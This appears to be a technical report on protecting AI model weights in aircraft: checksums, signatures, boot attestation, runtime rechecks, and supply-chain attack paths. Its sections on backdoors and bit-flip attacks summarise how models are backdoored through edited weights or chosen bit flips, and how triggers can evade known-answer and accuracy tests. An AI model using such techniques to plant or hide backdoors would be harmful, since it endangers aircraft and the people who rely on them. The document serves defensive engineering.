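A chain designed for ordinary software could stop after step 3, because the operating system treats the weights as data. An attacker could then change the model without altering any program. The weight estimator's power-on checksum belongs at step 4, but it detects only accidental damage.

Step 4 should check the copy in working memory, because the model runs from that copy. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the FAA, divides the process into the stored file, the transfer and the copy in memory. Each can fail in its own way. For example, the transfer might deliver every block undamaged but put two of them in the wrong order.

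### Four kinds of check

A 32-bit checksum has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If random damage scrambles a file, the new checksum is equally likely to be any of them, so it matches the old one about once in 4.3 billion cases. Even if the world's aircraft suffered 1,000 such corruptions a year, one would go undetected about every four million years.

A well-chosen cyclic redundancy code (CRC), which belongs to a stronger family of checksums, is also guaranteed to detect every error of up to a certain number of flipped bits, provided that the block of data is short enough. Koopman and colleagues add that when a fault scrambles much of the memory, this guarantee doesn't help and only the length of the check value matters.

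This arithmetic does not apply to someone who deliberately alters the file and recalculates the checksum. Even if they cannot replace the original checksum, an ordinary computer can search four billion variants of the altered file for one that matches it.

A keyed hash, also called a message authentication code, adds a secret key to the calculation, so nobody without the key can feasibly calculate the right value for an altered file. It is much faster to check than a signature, but anyone who can check it can also forge it, because both tasks use the same key.

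| Check | Random damage | Deliberate change | What must stay protected | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit checksum | Misses about 1 in 4.3 billion | No protection | Nothing secret | Memory faults during flight |
| Cryptographic hash | Practically never misses | Detects it if the reference is genuine | The reference hash | Entries in a signed list |
| Keyed hash | Practically never misses | Detects it | The secret key in the unit | Repeated checks within one unit |
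| Digital signature | Practically never misses | Detects it and identifies the signer | The signer's private key and the unit's copy of the public key | Files from another organisation |

A unit can use both a signature and a keyed hash. It verifies the supplier's signature when the weights arrive, then calculates a keyed hash of the weights with a key that never leaves its security hardware. At each later start, it checks only the keyed hash. Each unit needs its own key, because a leaked shared key would put the whole fleet at risk.

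### An engine controller and a satellite

*Securing Aircraft Engine Control Units* (Lentini, 2025) reports the overhead of a signature check, measured during an internship at the engine maker Avio Aero. The test unit was an NXP microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) with built-in security hardware. Its original loading program checked only a 32-bit CRC. Lentini added a digital signature based on elliptic curves, a public-key method with short keys, and had the security hardware verify it.

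Loading a program of about 120 KB took 52.6 seconds on average without the signature check. The thesis reports an average of 55.3 seconds with the check, 5% longer, but the 25 runs it lists average 54.5 seconds, 3.5% longer. The last seven of those runs took no more than 52.7 seconds, hardly longer than loading without the check, so the check could add even less time. Nearly all the loading time was spent sending the file over a slow data line. At the same speed, a 250 MB model would take about 30 hours to load.

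The unit rejected a program that Lentini had altered after signing, but it checks the signature only during loading. At every later start it checks only the CRC, so someone who bypassed the loading program and altered the memory directly could still make the altered program run. Lentini proposed a keyed hash as a stronger check at each start, and left this, protection against old versions and a full boot chain for future work.

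The signature's low overhead should carry over to an aircraft, because loading happens on the ground, where a few seconds make no difference. The evidence that the other results would carry over is weaker, because the test program only made a light blink, and a certified unit would need verification code developed to the assurance level of the function it protects.

*AegisSat* (Li, Novruzov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for satellites that run AI models. It uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a file. The design has signed model updates, version numbers that block old files, and a boot chain that begins in permanent memory. After an update, the satellite runs self-tests and compares the model's outputs with known results. If the satellite becomes unstable, it returns to a golden image, a tested configuration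 in memory that updates cannot overwrite.

The group built part of this on a development board and emulated the radio link from the ground. Over 25 trials each, installing a tiny image classifier took 495 milliseconds on average, and installing a simple circuit that shifts bits took 528 milliseconds. These times cover the whole procedure, including decryption, verification and reconfiguration. The group gives no time for an unprotected update, so we don't know how much time the security checks add. The classifier takes an image of only 6 × 6 pixels, so its installation time is a poor guide to the time for a large model.

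The boot chain and the tests after an update would suit an aircraft, but the automatic return to a golden image needs more care. Nobody can reach a satellite to repair it, so an old model that works is better than none. An aircraft does not need to run an outdated model, because it can stay on the ground.

### Refusing, recording and reporting

Secure boot blocks any component that fails verification, while measured boot lets each component start and records its hash. The two are easy to confuse because usage varies. *SRACARE* (2021), for instance, describes measured boot as an integrity check and uses "authenticated boot" only for confirming that software comes from an authorised supplier.

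Measured boot often relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can extend but not set freely. *An Efficient, Secure and Trusted Channel Protocol for Avionics Wireless Networks* (2016) proposes such chips for aircraft devices. Each register starts at zero, and the chip updates it as follows:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. If one weight has changed, the last hash and the final value both differ, even if the boot code, operating system and inference code are correct. A program that starts later cannot restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to that value.

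In remote attestation, another computer, called the verifier, checks the record inside the unit. The verifier sends the unit a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with its register values, and the verifier compares those values with the expected values from the configuration store. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old correct report. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) lists three roots of trust that attestation needs, one each for measuring the software, storing the measurements and reporting them.

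If someone changes one weight in the estimator, secure boot that includes the model prevents the estimator from starting. Measured boot alone lets it run the altered model but accurately records which model was loaded. Adding attestation to measured boot allows a maintenance computer or another unit on board to detect the change and alert the crew to disregard the estimate. An aircraft could use secure boot for the code and attestation before departure to check the full baseline, including units that cannot use secure boot.

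Attestation can delay flight tasks. Some designs protect the measuring code by forbidding interruptions while it runs, as *ASSURED* (2018) explains. If hashing 250 MB took 2.5 seconds without interruption, a task due every 10 milliseconds would miss 250 deadlines. Other designs allow interruptions but need a modified processor. The simplest solution for an aircraft is to finish the measurement before the flight functions start.

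The comparison is also reliable only if the reference is. If a device already contained a backdoor when engineers calculated its reference hash, attestation will accept the backdoored version as correct. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) tries to address this weakness by linking attestation to a separate inspection. Attestation will likewise accept a model that someone altered before its approval.

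### Checking again during the flight

Secure boot and measured boot check the model at startup, but radiation or a hardware fault can still change a bit in working memory an hour later. To catch such changes, the system keeps rechecking the model in small pieces between flight tasks.

Suppose that a unit holds a 250 MB model and checks one slice of 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) every 10 milliseconds:

250,000,000 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 3,815 slices

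3,815 × 10 ms ≈ 38 seconds per pass

If the unit has a reference value for each slice, corruption can go undetected for up to about 38 seconds, when a fault hits a slice just after its check, and for 19 seconds on average. If the unit has only one reference value for the whole model, it can detect corruption only at the end of each pass. Damage to a slice that the current pass has already covered then goes undetected until the end of the next pass, up to 76 seconds later. Koopman and colleagues describe systems that use both, with many CRCs for small blocks and one for all the data.

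Faster checking takes processor time away from other work. A processor that can hash 100 MB per second needs about 0.66 milliseconds for each slice, or 6.6% of its time. Halving the delay would double that share. Whether 38 seconds is short enough depends on the function. A model that guides an automatic landing could run on damaged weights for the last half-minute of the approach before the check reached them again. That model would need a full check just before the approach, or a second copy whose outputs the aircraft continuously compares with those of the first. The weight estimator runs once per takeoff and its network is small, so the unit could check all of it before each use.

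Repeated checks also prevent faults from accumulating. A CRC that is certain to detect up to five flipped bits in a block may miss six, but six bits in the same block are unlikely to flip within 38 seconds.

The checking mechanism can fail too. Koopman and colleagues work through an example in which an autopilot control panel sends altitude data to the autopilot. They assume that errors affect the critical bits in 0.29% of flight hours and that the error detector itself fails once in 10 million hours. The chance that the detector fails during a three-hour flight is then about 3 in 10 million, and the chance of both events is:

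0.0000003 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.9 in a billion

This result is just below the limit of one in a billion, but it would exceed the limit if nobody tested the detector for three and a half hours. The paper concludes that the aircraft has to test the detector regularly, in this example before each flight. To test a model check in the same way, the unit could process a deliberately damaged block and confirm that the check raises an alarm.

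### Test inputs with known outputs

Hashes show that the files are correct, but not that the computer calculates correctly with them. A known-answer test runs the model on stored inputs and compares its outputs with stored answers. It can reveal a faulty processor, swapped inputs or the wrong scaling. Valot and colleagues compared nine builds and found that a compiler setting had changed the last digits of the outputs in one of them. A known-answer test could also have caught this if it required exact agreement.

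Such tests take little time and storage for a small model. Valot and colleagues require the estimator's network to run in less than a millisecond, so testing it on 500 recorded takeoffs would take less than half a second. At 350 four-byte numbers per takeoff, the inputs would occupy 700 KB.

A test finds a change only if the change affects the output for one of the test inputs. Imagine that a model adds this term to its result:

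w × max(0, altitude − 0.8)

Altitude here is scaled to between 0 and 1. If every test input has an altitude below 0.8, the term is zero and the weight w has no effect. Someone could change w from 0.5 to 5, and the model would pass every test but give wrong results at high altitude. The limiter at the end of the weight estimator can also hide changes, because sums of 1.1 and 1.3 both become 1.

Adding known-answer tests helps detect changes that affect many inputs. If a change affects a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a change that affects 1% of inputs, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time and 500 tests less than 1% of the time. For a backdoor that affects one input in a million, 500 tests miss it 99.95% of the time. Known-answer tests therefore complement a hash, which detects a change to any weight but not a faulty calculation.

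### When a check fails

If the check fails, the unit can block the model from running, switch to an alternative, or keep running the model and warn the crew. The right choice depends on whether the aircraft is on the ground, how much it needs the function, and what else can provide it.

| Situation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A new file fails its signature check during loading | Keep the previous version if it is still approved |
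| The estimator's stored weights fail at power-up | Disable the estimate and use the traditional pessimistic sum |
| The copy in working memory fails in flight, but the stored file is intact | Mark the output invalid, copy the file again, repeat the tests, then resume |
| A model that helps control the aircraft fails in flight | Switch to another computer or a simpler conventional function |
| The model that chooses the colour of cabin lamps fails | Continue and report the fault to maintenance |

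On the ground, refusing to run a model that fails the check is usually safe, although it may delay the flight. The airline may still be able to depart with the function switched off if the aircraft's minimum equipment list, the approved list of equipment that may be out of service at departure, allows it. But if the aircraft departed with the function switched on and a warning light showing, it would be relying on a model outside its approved baseline.

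Refusing to run a model in flight can be dangerous. If three redundant computers run identical copies of a model and check them against the same damaged list, they could all reject a good model at once. An attacker could also get the model rejected by causing a false alarm, without forging anything. Any function the aircraft cannot do without therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the same files, such as conventional software with its own simpler control rules.

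If one unit falls back to an earlier version, the aircraft can also end up with a combination of versions that nobody has approved. Airbus warns that if A320 flight control computers run old and new software side by side, the left and right ailerons may not move together, and actuators on the same elevator may work against each other. A similar conflict could occur if one of two computers returned to version 3 of a flight control model while the other kept version 4. The configuration store should therefore list each permitted fallback for the aircraft as a whole.

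## How much harm can a small change to a model's weights do?

A hash can show that a model has changed, but not how much the change matters. Most single-bit changes do not affect a network's accuracy, but a few ruin it. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on image classifiers. Their results help determine how often an aircraft should recheck its weights and which changes the checks must catch.

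### Where the changed bit sits

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 fraction bits that supply the digits. For a weight of 0.5, the effect of a flip depends on its position:

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

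Changing a weight's top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. That bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, where most trained weights lie, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous.

Many deployed models are quantised, which means they store their weights as small integers. In an 8-bit integer, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The number 5 is 4 + 1, so flipping its top bit gives 5 − 128 = −123, while flipping its lowest bit gives 4. A single flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, but that can be enough to change the network's answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give an example in which this happens when flipping the top bit of one weight in the last layer changes it from 85 to −43.

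In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) flipped bits in six 8-bit networks that output a number instead of a category, as the helicopter weight estimator does. The top bit accounted for 55.5% of the damage, the next bit for 31.6%, and the other six together for 12.8%.

Even a sum of −10³⁸ would not look wrong in the weight estimator, because its limiter would turn it into the helicopter's empty weight.

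### Random faults and chosen ones

*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) describes an early search for the bits in a network's weights that do the most damage when flipped. In tests on networks that sort small images into ten classes, fewer than 20 chosen flips usually reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) applied the search to ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Ten chosen flips cut its accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%. In earlier work that they cite, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

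The gap is so wide because few bits do much harm when flipped. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quantised ResNet-18 has 93 million bits. In 100 searches of ten flips each, Li and colleagues found that 913 of the 1,000 chosen flips were in top bits, mostly of weights close to zero. Flipping the top bit of a near-zero weight makes it one of the largest in its layer. *DeepNcode* (2024) reports that 80.4% of the weights altered in 3,700 attacks on 8-bit networks, by three methods, had a changed top bit.

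These searches needed the exact weights and usually some representative data. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) states the early work's usual assumption that the attacker knows the whole model and can flip any bit in memory. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) removed the need for data by using only the weights to choose which sign bits to flip. When Rahaman and colleagues tested that approach, 100 flips lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%.

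### Radiation at cruising altitude

Radiation flips bits at random. *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (2019) attributes most upsets on the ground to neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from the chip's own packaging. A particle releases charge in the silicon, and if enough charge collects in a memory cell, the stored bit flips. Neutrons are far more common at altitude, and shielding stops few of them. Airbus suspected solar radiation when flight-control data became corrupted on an A320 in 2025.

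Ma and Bloom cite a rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ upsets per bit per hour at 12 km. For a 250 MB model in unprotected memory, that gives:

250,000,000 × 8 × 4 × 10⁻¹¹ = 0.08 upsets per hour

This is one upset every 12.5 hours. If the weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so one of those flips about every 400 hours.

Ma and Bloom conclude that commercial avionics does not need the repair method they developed, because only four bits in ten million would flip in 10,000 hours. At that rate, their largest test network, which has 563,656 bits, would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a bit flip over the same period. The 250 MB model would have about 800 flips. Most would be harmless, but a safety assessment also has to account for the rare harmful flip.

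*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports direct measurements of bit changes in a chip running a small neural network in a neutron beam. The beam changed 492 bits, on average one every 46 seconds. The network used only 3.9% of the memory, so the beam changed one of the network's bits only about every 20 minutes.

Error-correcting memory typically stores eight check bits with every 64-bit word of data. It corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. For the 250 MB model, the chance that two separate upsets hit the same word during a ten-hour flight is about 1.3 in 100 million. If the computer also corrected the stored words every 38 seconds, errors would have less time to accumulate in the same word, and the chance would fall by a factor of nearly a thousand.

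This calculation assumes that each particle flips one bit. Based on simulations of memory chips, Ma and Bloom assume that a third of strikes flip several neighbouring bits. Designers can assign neighbouring cells to different words, so that one strike leaves a single, correctable error in each affected word.

### Flips that a program can cause

The main memory of most computers, DRAM, stores each bit as a charge in a cell and refreshes it many times a second. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough between refreshes, the neighbouring rows leak charge faster and some of their bits flip. This effect is called Rowhammer. It is a security problem because a program can use it to change data it has no permission to write to.

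In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped only eight bits in the memory of a graphics card, the type of processor that runs most large neural networks. In each of five image classifiers, flipping the top exponent bit of one 16-bit weight cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. The attacker had to run a program on the same card, and error correction had to be off. Some users leave it off because it can slow the card by up to 10% and takes up 6% of its memory (*GPUBreach*, 2026).

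Switching on error correction would have repaired those isolated flips. But a year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card, enough that some landed in the same protected block of 16 bytes. They counted 387 blocks with two flips, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two blocks with three flips, which it can mistake for a repairable error. On the card they tested with error correction on, an uncorrectable error occurred about once an hour and forced a reset. The card took about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting such an error, and programs could use the damaged data during that time. An avionics computer would need to withhold the data from the model as soon as the error was detected.

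Attackers may not need to know the weights either. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) examines the few numbers that quantised models keep at high precision. An 8-bit layer multiplies weights by inputs, sums the products as a 32-bit integer, and adds a 32-bit constant called a bias. Flipping one bit of a weight changes the sum by at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, while flipping the second-highest bit of the bias changes it by 2³⁰, 65,536 times as much.

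In their version of ResNet-18, flipping one random bit among the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a bit among the 8-bit weights. The high-precision numbers make up less than 10% of the bits in the image models, and usually far less, so random flips across a whole model seldom hit them. On a real server, the group reduced the accuracy of ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. The attacker had to run an ordinary program on the same machine and know the network's structure, but didn't need its weights or any data.

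### Which of these conditions exist on an aircraft

None of the disturbance experiments used an avionics computer. All of them required the attacker's program to run on the same computer as the model, which controlled, signed loading is partly meant to prevent. If the computer runs only approved software and has error-correcting memory, an outsider has no way to start the attack. A model small enough to stay in on-chip memory also avoids DRAM. Abumandour and colleagues note that lasers can cause faults in on-chip memory, but someone with that access to the hardware could more easily install a different model.

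Shared avionics computers need more care because disturbance passes between physically neighbouring memory rows, whatever partition they belong to. Partitioning prevents the cabin lighting software from addressing the flight functions' memory, but it might not contain a malicious program that an attacker got into the least critical partition. The integrator could physically separate the partitions' rows. Abumandour and colleagues discuss two such designs for ordinary computers, one that can take up to half the memory and another that adds 7.2% on average. Either should stop the attack, because the malicious program could disturb only its own rows.

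The experimental conditions are much more realistic for a model on a tablet or a commercial graphics card that also runs other software than for one on a closed flight computer. An airline should not assume that results from the flight computer apply to those devices.

### Backdoors from edited weights

An attacker may prefer a model that works normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. The edit can hide in a term that is zero for ordinary inputs, like the altitude term that known-answer tests can miss:

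w × max(0, s − 0.9)

Here s measures how closely the input resembles an unusual pattern, and it stays below 0.9 for ordinary inputs. If someone raises w from 0.01 to 10 and an input with the pattern brings s to 1, the term is 1 instead of 0.001, which is enough to push the weight estimator's output across its whole range.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that direct edits to a network's weights can create backdoors without poisoned training data. The paper assumes an attacker in the supply chain who can change the weights before delivery. The backdoors worked more than 96% of the time across four datasets and four network designs, and evaded many methods for finding or removing them.

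Flipping a single bit in a model's weights can plant a backdoor. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, did this to models with full-precision weights. The trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports a similar method with 98.9% average success and no average loss of accuracy.

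Producing the right flip in real memory is harder. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) were the first to do it from start to finish on actual hardware, in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that such attacks overlook the unintended flips that accompany the chosen ones, and that success on one memory chip may not carry over to another. They designed their backdoor around the weak cells of each chip. On three chips, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time while normal accuracy stayed above 83%. Their attacker had the weights, a program on the same machine and a prior survey of its memory. A careful accuracy test might detect a loss of this size, since an undamaged network of one of the types they attacked scored about 90% in the RADAR experiments.

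A test on 2,110 images would not detect a 0.06% loss of accuracy, because chance alone moves the score of a classifier that is right 95% of the time by about half a percentage point. The weight estimator could become much less accurate and still meet its limit of 3% average error. If it were wrong by 50% of maximum takeoff weight in one takeoff out of 100, its average error would rise only from 1.9% to about 2.4%. It would probably miss its R² target, because R² depends on squared errors. But if the errors occur only with a trigger that is absent from the test data, neither figure changes.

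An acceptance test based on accuracy therefore cannot show that the weights are unedited. Comparing their hashes with those computed on the training computer can reveal any edit made after the original hashes were computed.

### Defences designed for weights in memory

Engineers have developed checks that use less time or memory than a full hash, or that also repair the damage they detect. *Crossfire* (2025) combines a short hash for each layer with a repair method. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides error-correcting data in the least important bits of the weights, using a secret key. BARE-AI monitors statistics of the values inside a running network.

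| Defence | Reported protection | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped checksums (RADAR) | Detected 9.6 of 10 chosen flips | Under 1% more time and 5.6 KB for ResNet-18 | Opposite flips can cancel; smaller changes can pass |
| Short hash per layer (Crossfire) | Detected every tested set of flips with two bytes or more | Hashing time and a few bytes per layer | A one-byte hash missed up to 0.66% |
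| Range limits | No fewer successful attacks on six 8-bit models | Almost none | Wrong values can lie within the limits |
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flip per word and detects two | 12.5% more memory with 64-bit words | Three flips can pass as a repairable error |
| Three copies and a vote | Outvotes damage to one copy | Three times the storage and computation | All copies can come from the same wrong file |
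| Activity monitors (BARE-AI) | Detected 70–98% of attacks, depending on the bits changed | About 10% more delay, under 4% more chip area | False alarms in 2–15% of cases |
| Hidden parity (SANAI) | Accuracy within about one point with up to 12% of bits flipped | No extra memory, 0.41% more chip area | Assumes that the layers holding the parity are undamaged |

RADAR adds up the weights in each group and stores two bits that show whether the sum has changed by a large amount. For a group with the weights 5, 20 and −8, the sum is 17. If the top bit of the 5 flips, the sum falls to −111 and both bits change. If the top bit of the −8 also flips, that weight becomes 120, the sum returns to 17 and the check misses both flips. Li and colleagues make such offsetting flips harder to arrange by drawing each group's weights from across the layer and using a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights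 in the sum. The check can also miss a flip in the second-highest bit, which turns the 5 into 69 and leaves both bits unchanged.

After an alarm, RADAR sets the whole group of weights to zero. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to between 61% and 66%, depending on the group size. The repaired network still differs from the approved one, so an aircraft should respond to the alarm by reloading the original weights instead.

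Range limits work best against the very large values that bit flips in the exponent produce in floating-point models. They did not help in the tests by Abumandour and colleagues because 8-bit calculations already cut off values at nearly the same limits. A damaged bias can push a value to its permitted maximum for every input, and a range limit leaves it there.

The activity monitors' false alarms would be a serious drawback in service. BARE-AI detected a single random flip 91.3% of the time and raised false alarms in 4.2% of cases. At that rate, a computer that checked the weight estimator at each takeoff would discard a good estimate about once in 24 flights. A 32-bit checksum of the weights raises a false alarm only if the stored checksum or the checking process is faulty. The monitors might still be useful for faults in the calculation, which a checksum of the weights cannot detect.

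Some defences change the model they protect. SANAI overwrites low-order bits, and *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes a way to protect floating-point weights that modifies some of them. Protecting too many weights this way can alter the model too much. The supplier would have to apply either method before the final tests and signature. *ObfusBFA* (2025) inserts dummy layers and neurons to confuse an attacker, which adds 6.6% to the time taken, and reports complete protection against attacks on overall accuracy. Abumandour and colleagues argue that it would not stop their own attack, because it relies on random flips doing little harm.

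Protecting only the most important weights takes fewer resources than keeping three complete copies. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, attacks with up to ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 88.87% on average, and protecting about 1% of the parameters eliminated the loss. Protecting the same share of MobileNet-V2's parameters still left a loss of 44.3%. A supplier would therefore have to test the selection on each model and repeat the test after retraining, because different weights may have become critical.

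## Where can an attacker enter the update pathway?

An attacker who can get an aircraft to install a different model does not need a program on the flight computer or detailed knowledge of its hardware, both of which are required to flip chosen bits in the computer's memory. Aircraft increasingly have no mechanical backup for their electronics, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *Secure Software Distribution & Loading Recommendations* (2021) warns that tampered software could therefore affect anything from the safety of a flight to aviation worldwide.

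The table follows a software part from the supplier to the aircraft, then the recorded flight data back to the ground.

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Possible effect | Main control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | An account on the supplier's development computers | Altered weights or code get a genuine signature | A second, independent build | Both builds may start from the same altered input |
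| Signing keys | The private key, or control of the computer that uses it | Any file passes as the supplier's | Protected hardware, two approvers, a log | Aircraft may load forged parts before anyone notices |
| Distribution servers | A login, or a server left open to the internet | Someone copies, delays or deletes parts | Access control, signatures, a second delivery route | Nobody can recall stolen copies |
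| Airline store | The airline's network or a staff account | An old or wrong genuine part reaches the loader | Signed configuration store | Someone may alter the list before the airline signs it |
| Maintenance laptop | Malware, or a few minutes alone with the laptop | Altered parts, or false reports to the mechanic | A dedicated device without administrator rights | Older aircraft cannot detect a forgery |
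| Portable loader | The device itself or its server connection | An unchecked file goes to the aircraft | Secure boot, seals, signature checks | Many units accept any loader |
| Aircraft network | Control of another connected device | Loading requests come from the wrong source | Gateways and ground-only interlocks | The gateway software may have flaws |
| Receiving unit | A route to its maintenance interface | A malicious program or model runs | Signature check in the unit, secure boot | The checking code may have flaws |
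| Return path | The recorder, the download link or a ground server | False or missing flight data | The aircraft signs and numbers its recordings | Readings may be false before the aircraft signs them |

### Who could get that far

*Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems*, a taxonomy of attacks from Ben-Gurion University, sorts attackers into six tiers, from individuals who use techniques they find on the internet up to intelligence agencies. It rates how likely each tier is to have each of 26 capabilities, such as transmitting radio signals, boarding the aircraft or tampering with the supply chain. It rates supply-chain tampering and access to the crew's devices as improbable for individuals, ordinary criminals and political hackers, but feasible for organised crime, hired specialists and states. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not counts of real attacks.

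The taxonomy follows MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups attackers' methods by purpose, such as gaining access to a system or keeping it. The taxonomy lists modified loadable software as a way to keep access because the software survives a restart. It also lists three attacks that use loadable parts to insert false data into the flight management system, corrupt its navigation data or install malicious airline modifiable information. All three change data or settings, a category that also includes a model's weights.

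### The build system and the signing key

The build system is the group of computers that turn source code and a trained model into a loadable part. An attacker who can change files there doesn't need to forge a signature, because the supplier's staff will sign the result. To make this harder, a second team can build the part on separate computers. If the build is repeatable to the last bit, a change on one set of computers will make the two parts' hashes differ. Comparing hashes won't reveal a change to the shared input, so for the helicopter weight estimator, the second team should get the hash of the weights directly from the training computer, not from the first team.

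Suppliers also build with other people's software. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) includes software bills of materials, which list the components in a product, among the defences for flight management systems. If someone discovers malicious code in a model-conversion library, a supplier whose lists include its build tools can quickly identify the affected parts, but the lists offer no protection before then.

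An attacker can copy a signing key or use it where the supplier keeps it. With a copy, the attacker can sign any number of parts elsewhere, and the supplier will have no record of them. A hardware security module prevents copying because it is a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. The attacker then has to break into the supplier's network and request each signature there, and the supplier can log every request and require two people to approve it.

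The log is also useful after a key is stolen. Suppose someone copies a key on 1 March and the supplier discovers this on 1 June. Parts with a trusted timestamp from before 1 March are still safe to accept, but every signature from the following three months is suspect. If the log lists 40 signatures for that period, the supplier can check those 40 parts and sign them again with a new key. If the log is complete, a 41st part from that period must be a forgery. Loaders could reject that part even before anyone knew of the theft if they looked up every new part in a published copy of the log. At an airport without a connection, however, their copy might be too old to include a genuine new part.

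### Servers open to the internet

Signatures reveal changes to files on a server but do not stop anyone from reading them. In September 2018, Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive used an ordinary web search to find a Boeing server that exposed software for the onboard networks of the 787 and 737. According to IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check Reversing the 787s Core Network* (2019), Boeing replied in less than two hours and fixed the problem within about a day. IOActive also found two vulnerable, internet-accessible airline servers that handle loadable parts for Boeing aircraft.

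A similar search in 2021 led to cockpit display software that Collins Aerospace had developed to level A. In *Reverse Engineering of DAL-A Certified Avionics*, Santamarta (2022) reports that anyone could download the loadable parts from the supplier's support portal without logging in. He found several flaws by studying the files but had no display on which to test them. Collins acknowledged "defects" and planned to correct them, but denied that they affected operational safety.

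A leak of this kind would be particularly useful to someone attacking a model, because most of the searches for harmful bit flips required the exact weights, and the loadable part contains them. The supplier can close the server, but the attacker's copy stays useful for as long as aircraft use that version.

### Laptops and loaders

Airport security keeps most strangers away from the aircraft, but the tools that mechanics take there also connect to other networks. On older aircraft, according to Pen Test Partners' *Updating Airplanes*, an engineer usually downloads an update to a laptop, transfers it to a data loader, and uploads it from the loader at the aircraft. The security firm calls these laptops "a minefield", partly because some update programs need administrator rights to work properly. Malware on such a laptop may gain the same rights and be able to change the update program or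 its files.

When updates arrived on disks by post, the only proof of origin was the sender's address on the package. Electronic delivery made impersonation harder, but Pen Test Partners was seriously concerned that attackers could break into the file servers. The firm also says that engineers load navigation data separately into each of an aircraft's two flight management systems, then compare the copies. This comparison can reveal a failed load but not a forged file, because both systems would hold the same forgery.

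Pen Test Partners thinks that newer aircraft types, which support signed updates, are in a much better position, and that the main challenge is keeping older aircraft secure until they retire. Airlines can do much of this on the ground by replacing general-purpose laptops with dedicated loading devices. Chris Kuske of Teledyne Controls, quoted by Aerospace Innovations, says security is expanding from the aircraft to the tools that connect to it.

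Connection mistakes can undo such precautions. Pen Test Partners has seen electronic flight bags, the tablets or laptops that replace the crew's paper documents, accidentally connected to the passenger network. Such a connection could expose weaknesses in the devices. Aviation Week's *Cybersleuths Pinpoint Cockpit Vulnerabilities* reports that the firm found many weaknesses in a flight bag on a Boeing 747.

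### Flaws in the code that reads a part

Before a computer can install a part, code called a parser must determine where the header ends, how many files follow and where the signature is. If a file lists a name as 20 characters long but the name has 2,000, a badly written parser may write the extra characters over other data in memory. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the computer. Requiring a signature does not prevent this if the parser runs before the signature check.

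The computer should verify the whole package as a plain sequence of bytes before it interprets the contents. It still has to parse a little of the package first to find the signature and read the certificate. The supplier can keep this parsing code short, test it with millions of malformed files and run it in a partition that cannot write to the memory of flight functions.

Mathematical analysis can find errors in the design. In *Security Architecture and Formal Analysis of an Airplane Software Distribution System*, von Oheimb, Maidl and Robinson (2008) argued that such a critical system calls for formal modelling and verification, the most precise method available. Engineers can use this method to prove that, under certain assumptions, a sequence of messages never leads to a forged part being accepted. But a parser that writes past the end of its memory can defeat a correct design, and the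 proof will not reveal this flaw unless it also covers the code.

### The Boeing 787 dispute

Santamarta found errors of this kind in the software from the Boeing server. The software came from a Honeywell module that runs maintenance functions on the 787 and loads software into other equipment. The module connects to the avionics network but runs a version of a commercial operating system that is not certified for avionics. IOActive described how an attacker who already controlled another connected device, such as the entertainment system, might use the errors to reach that network. The attacker could then try to start software updates in equipment such as the engine, brake and electrical power controllers.

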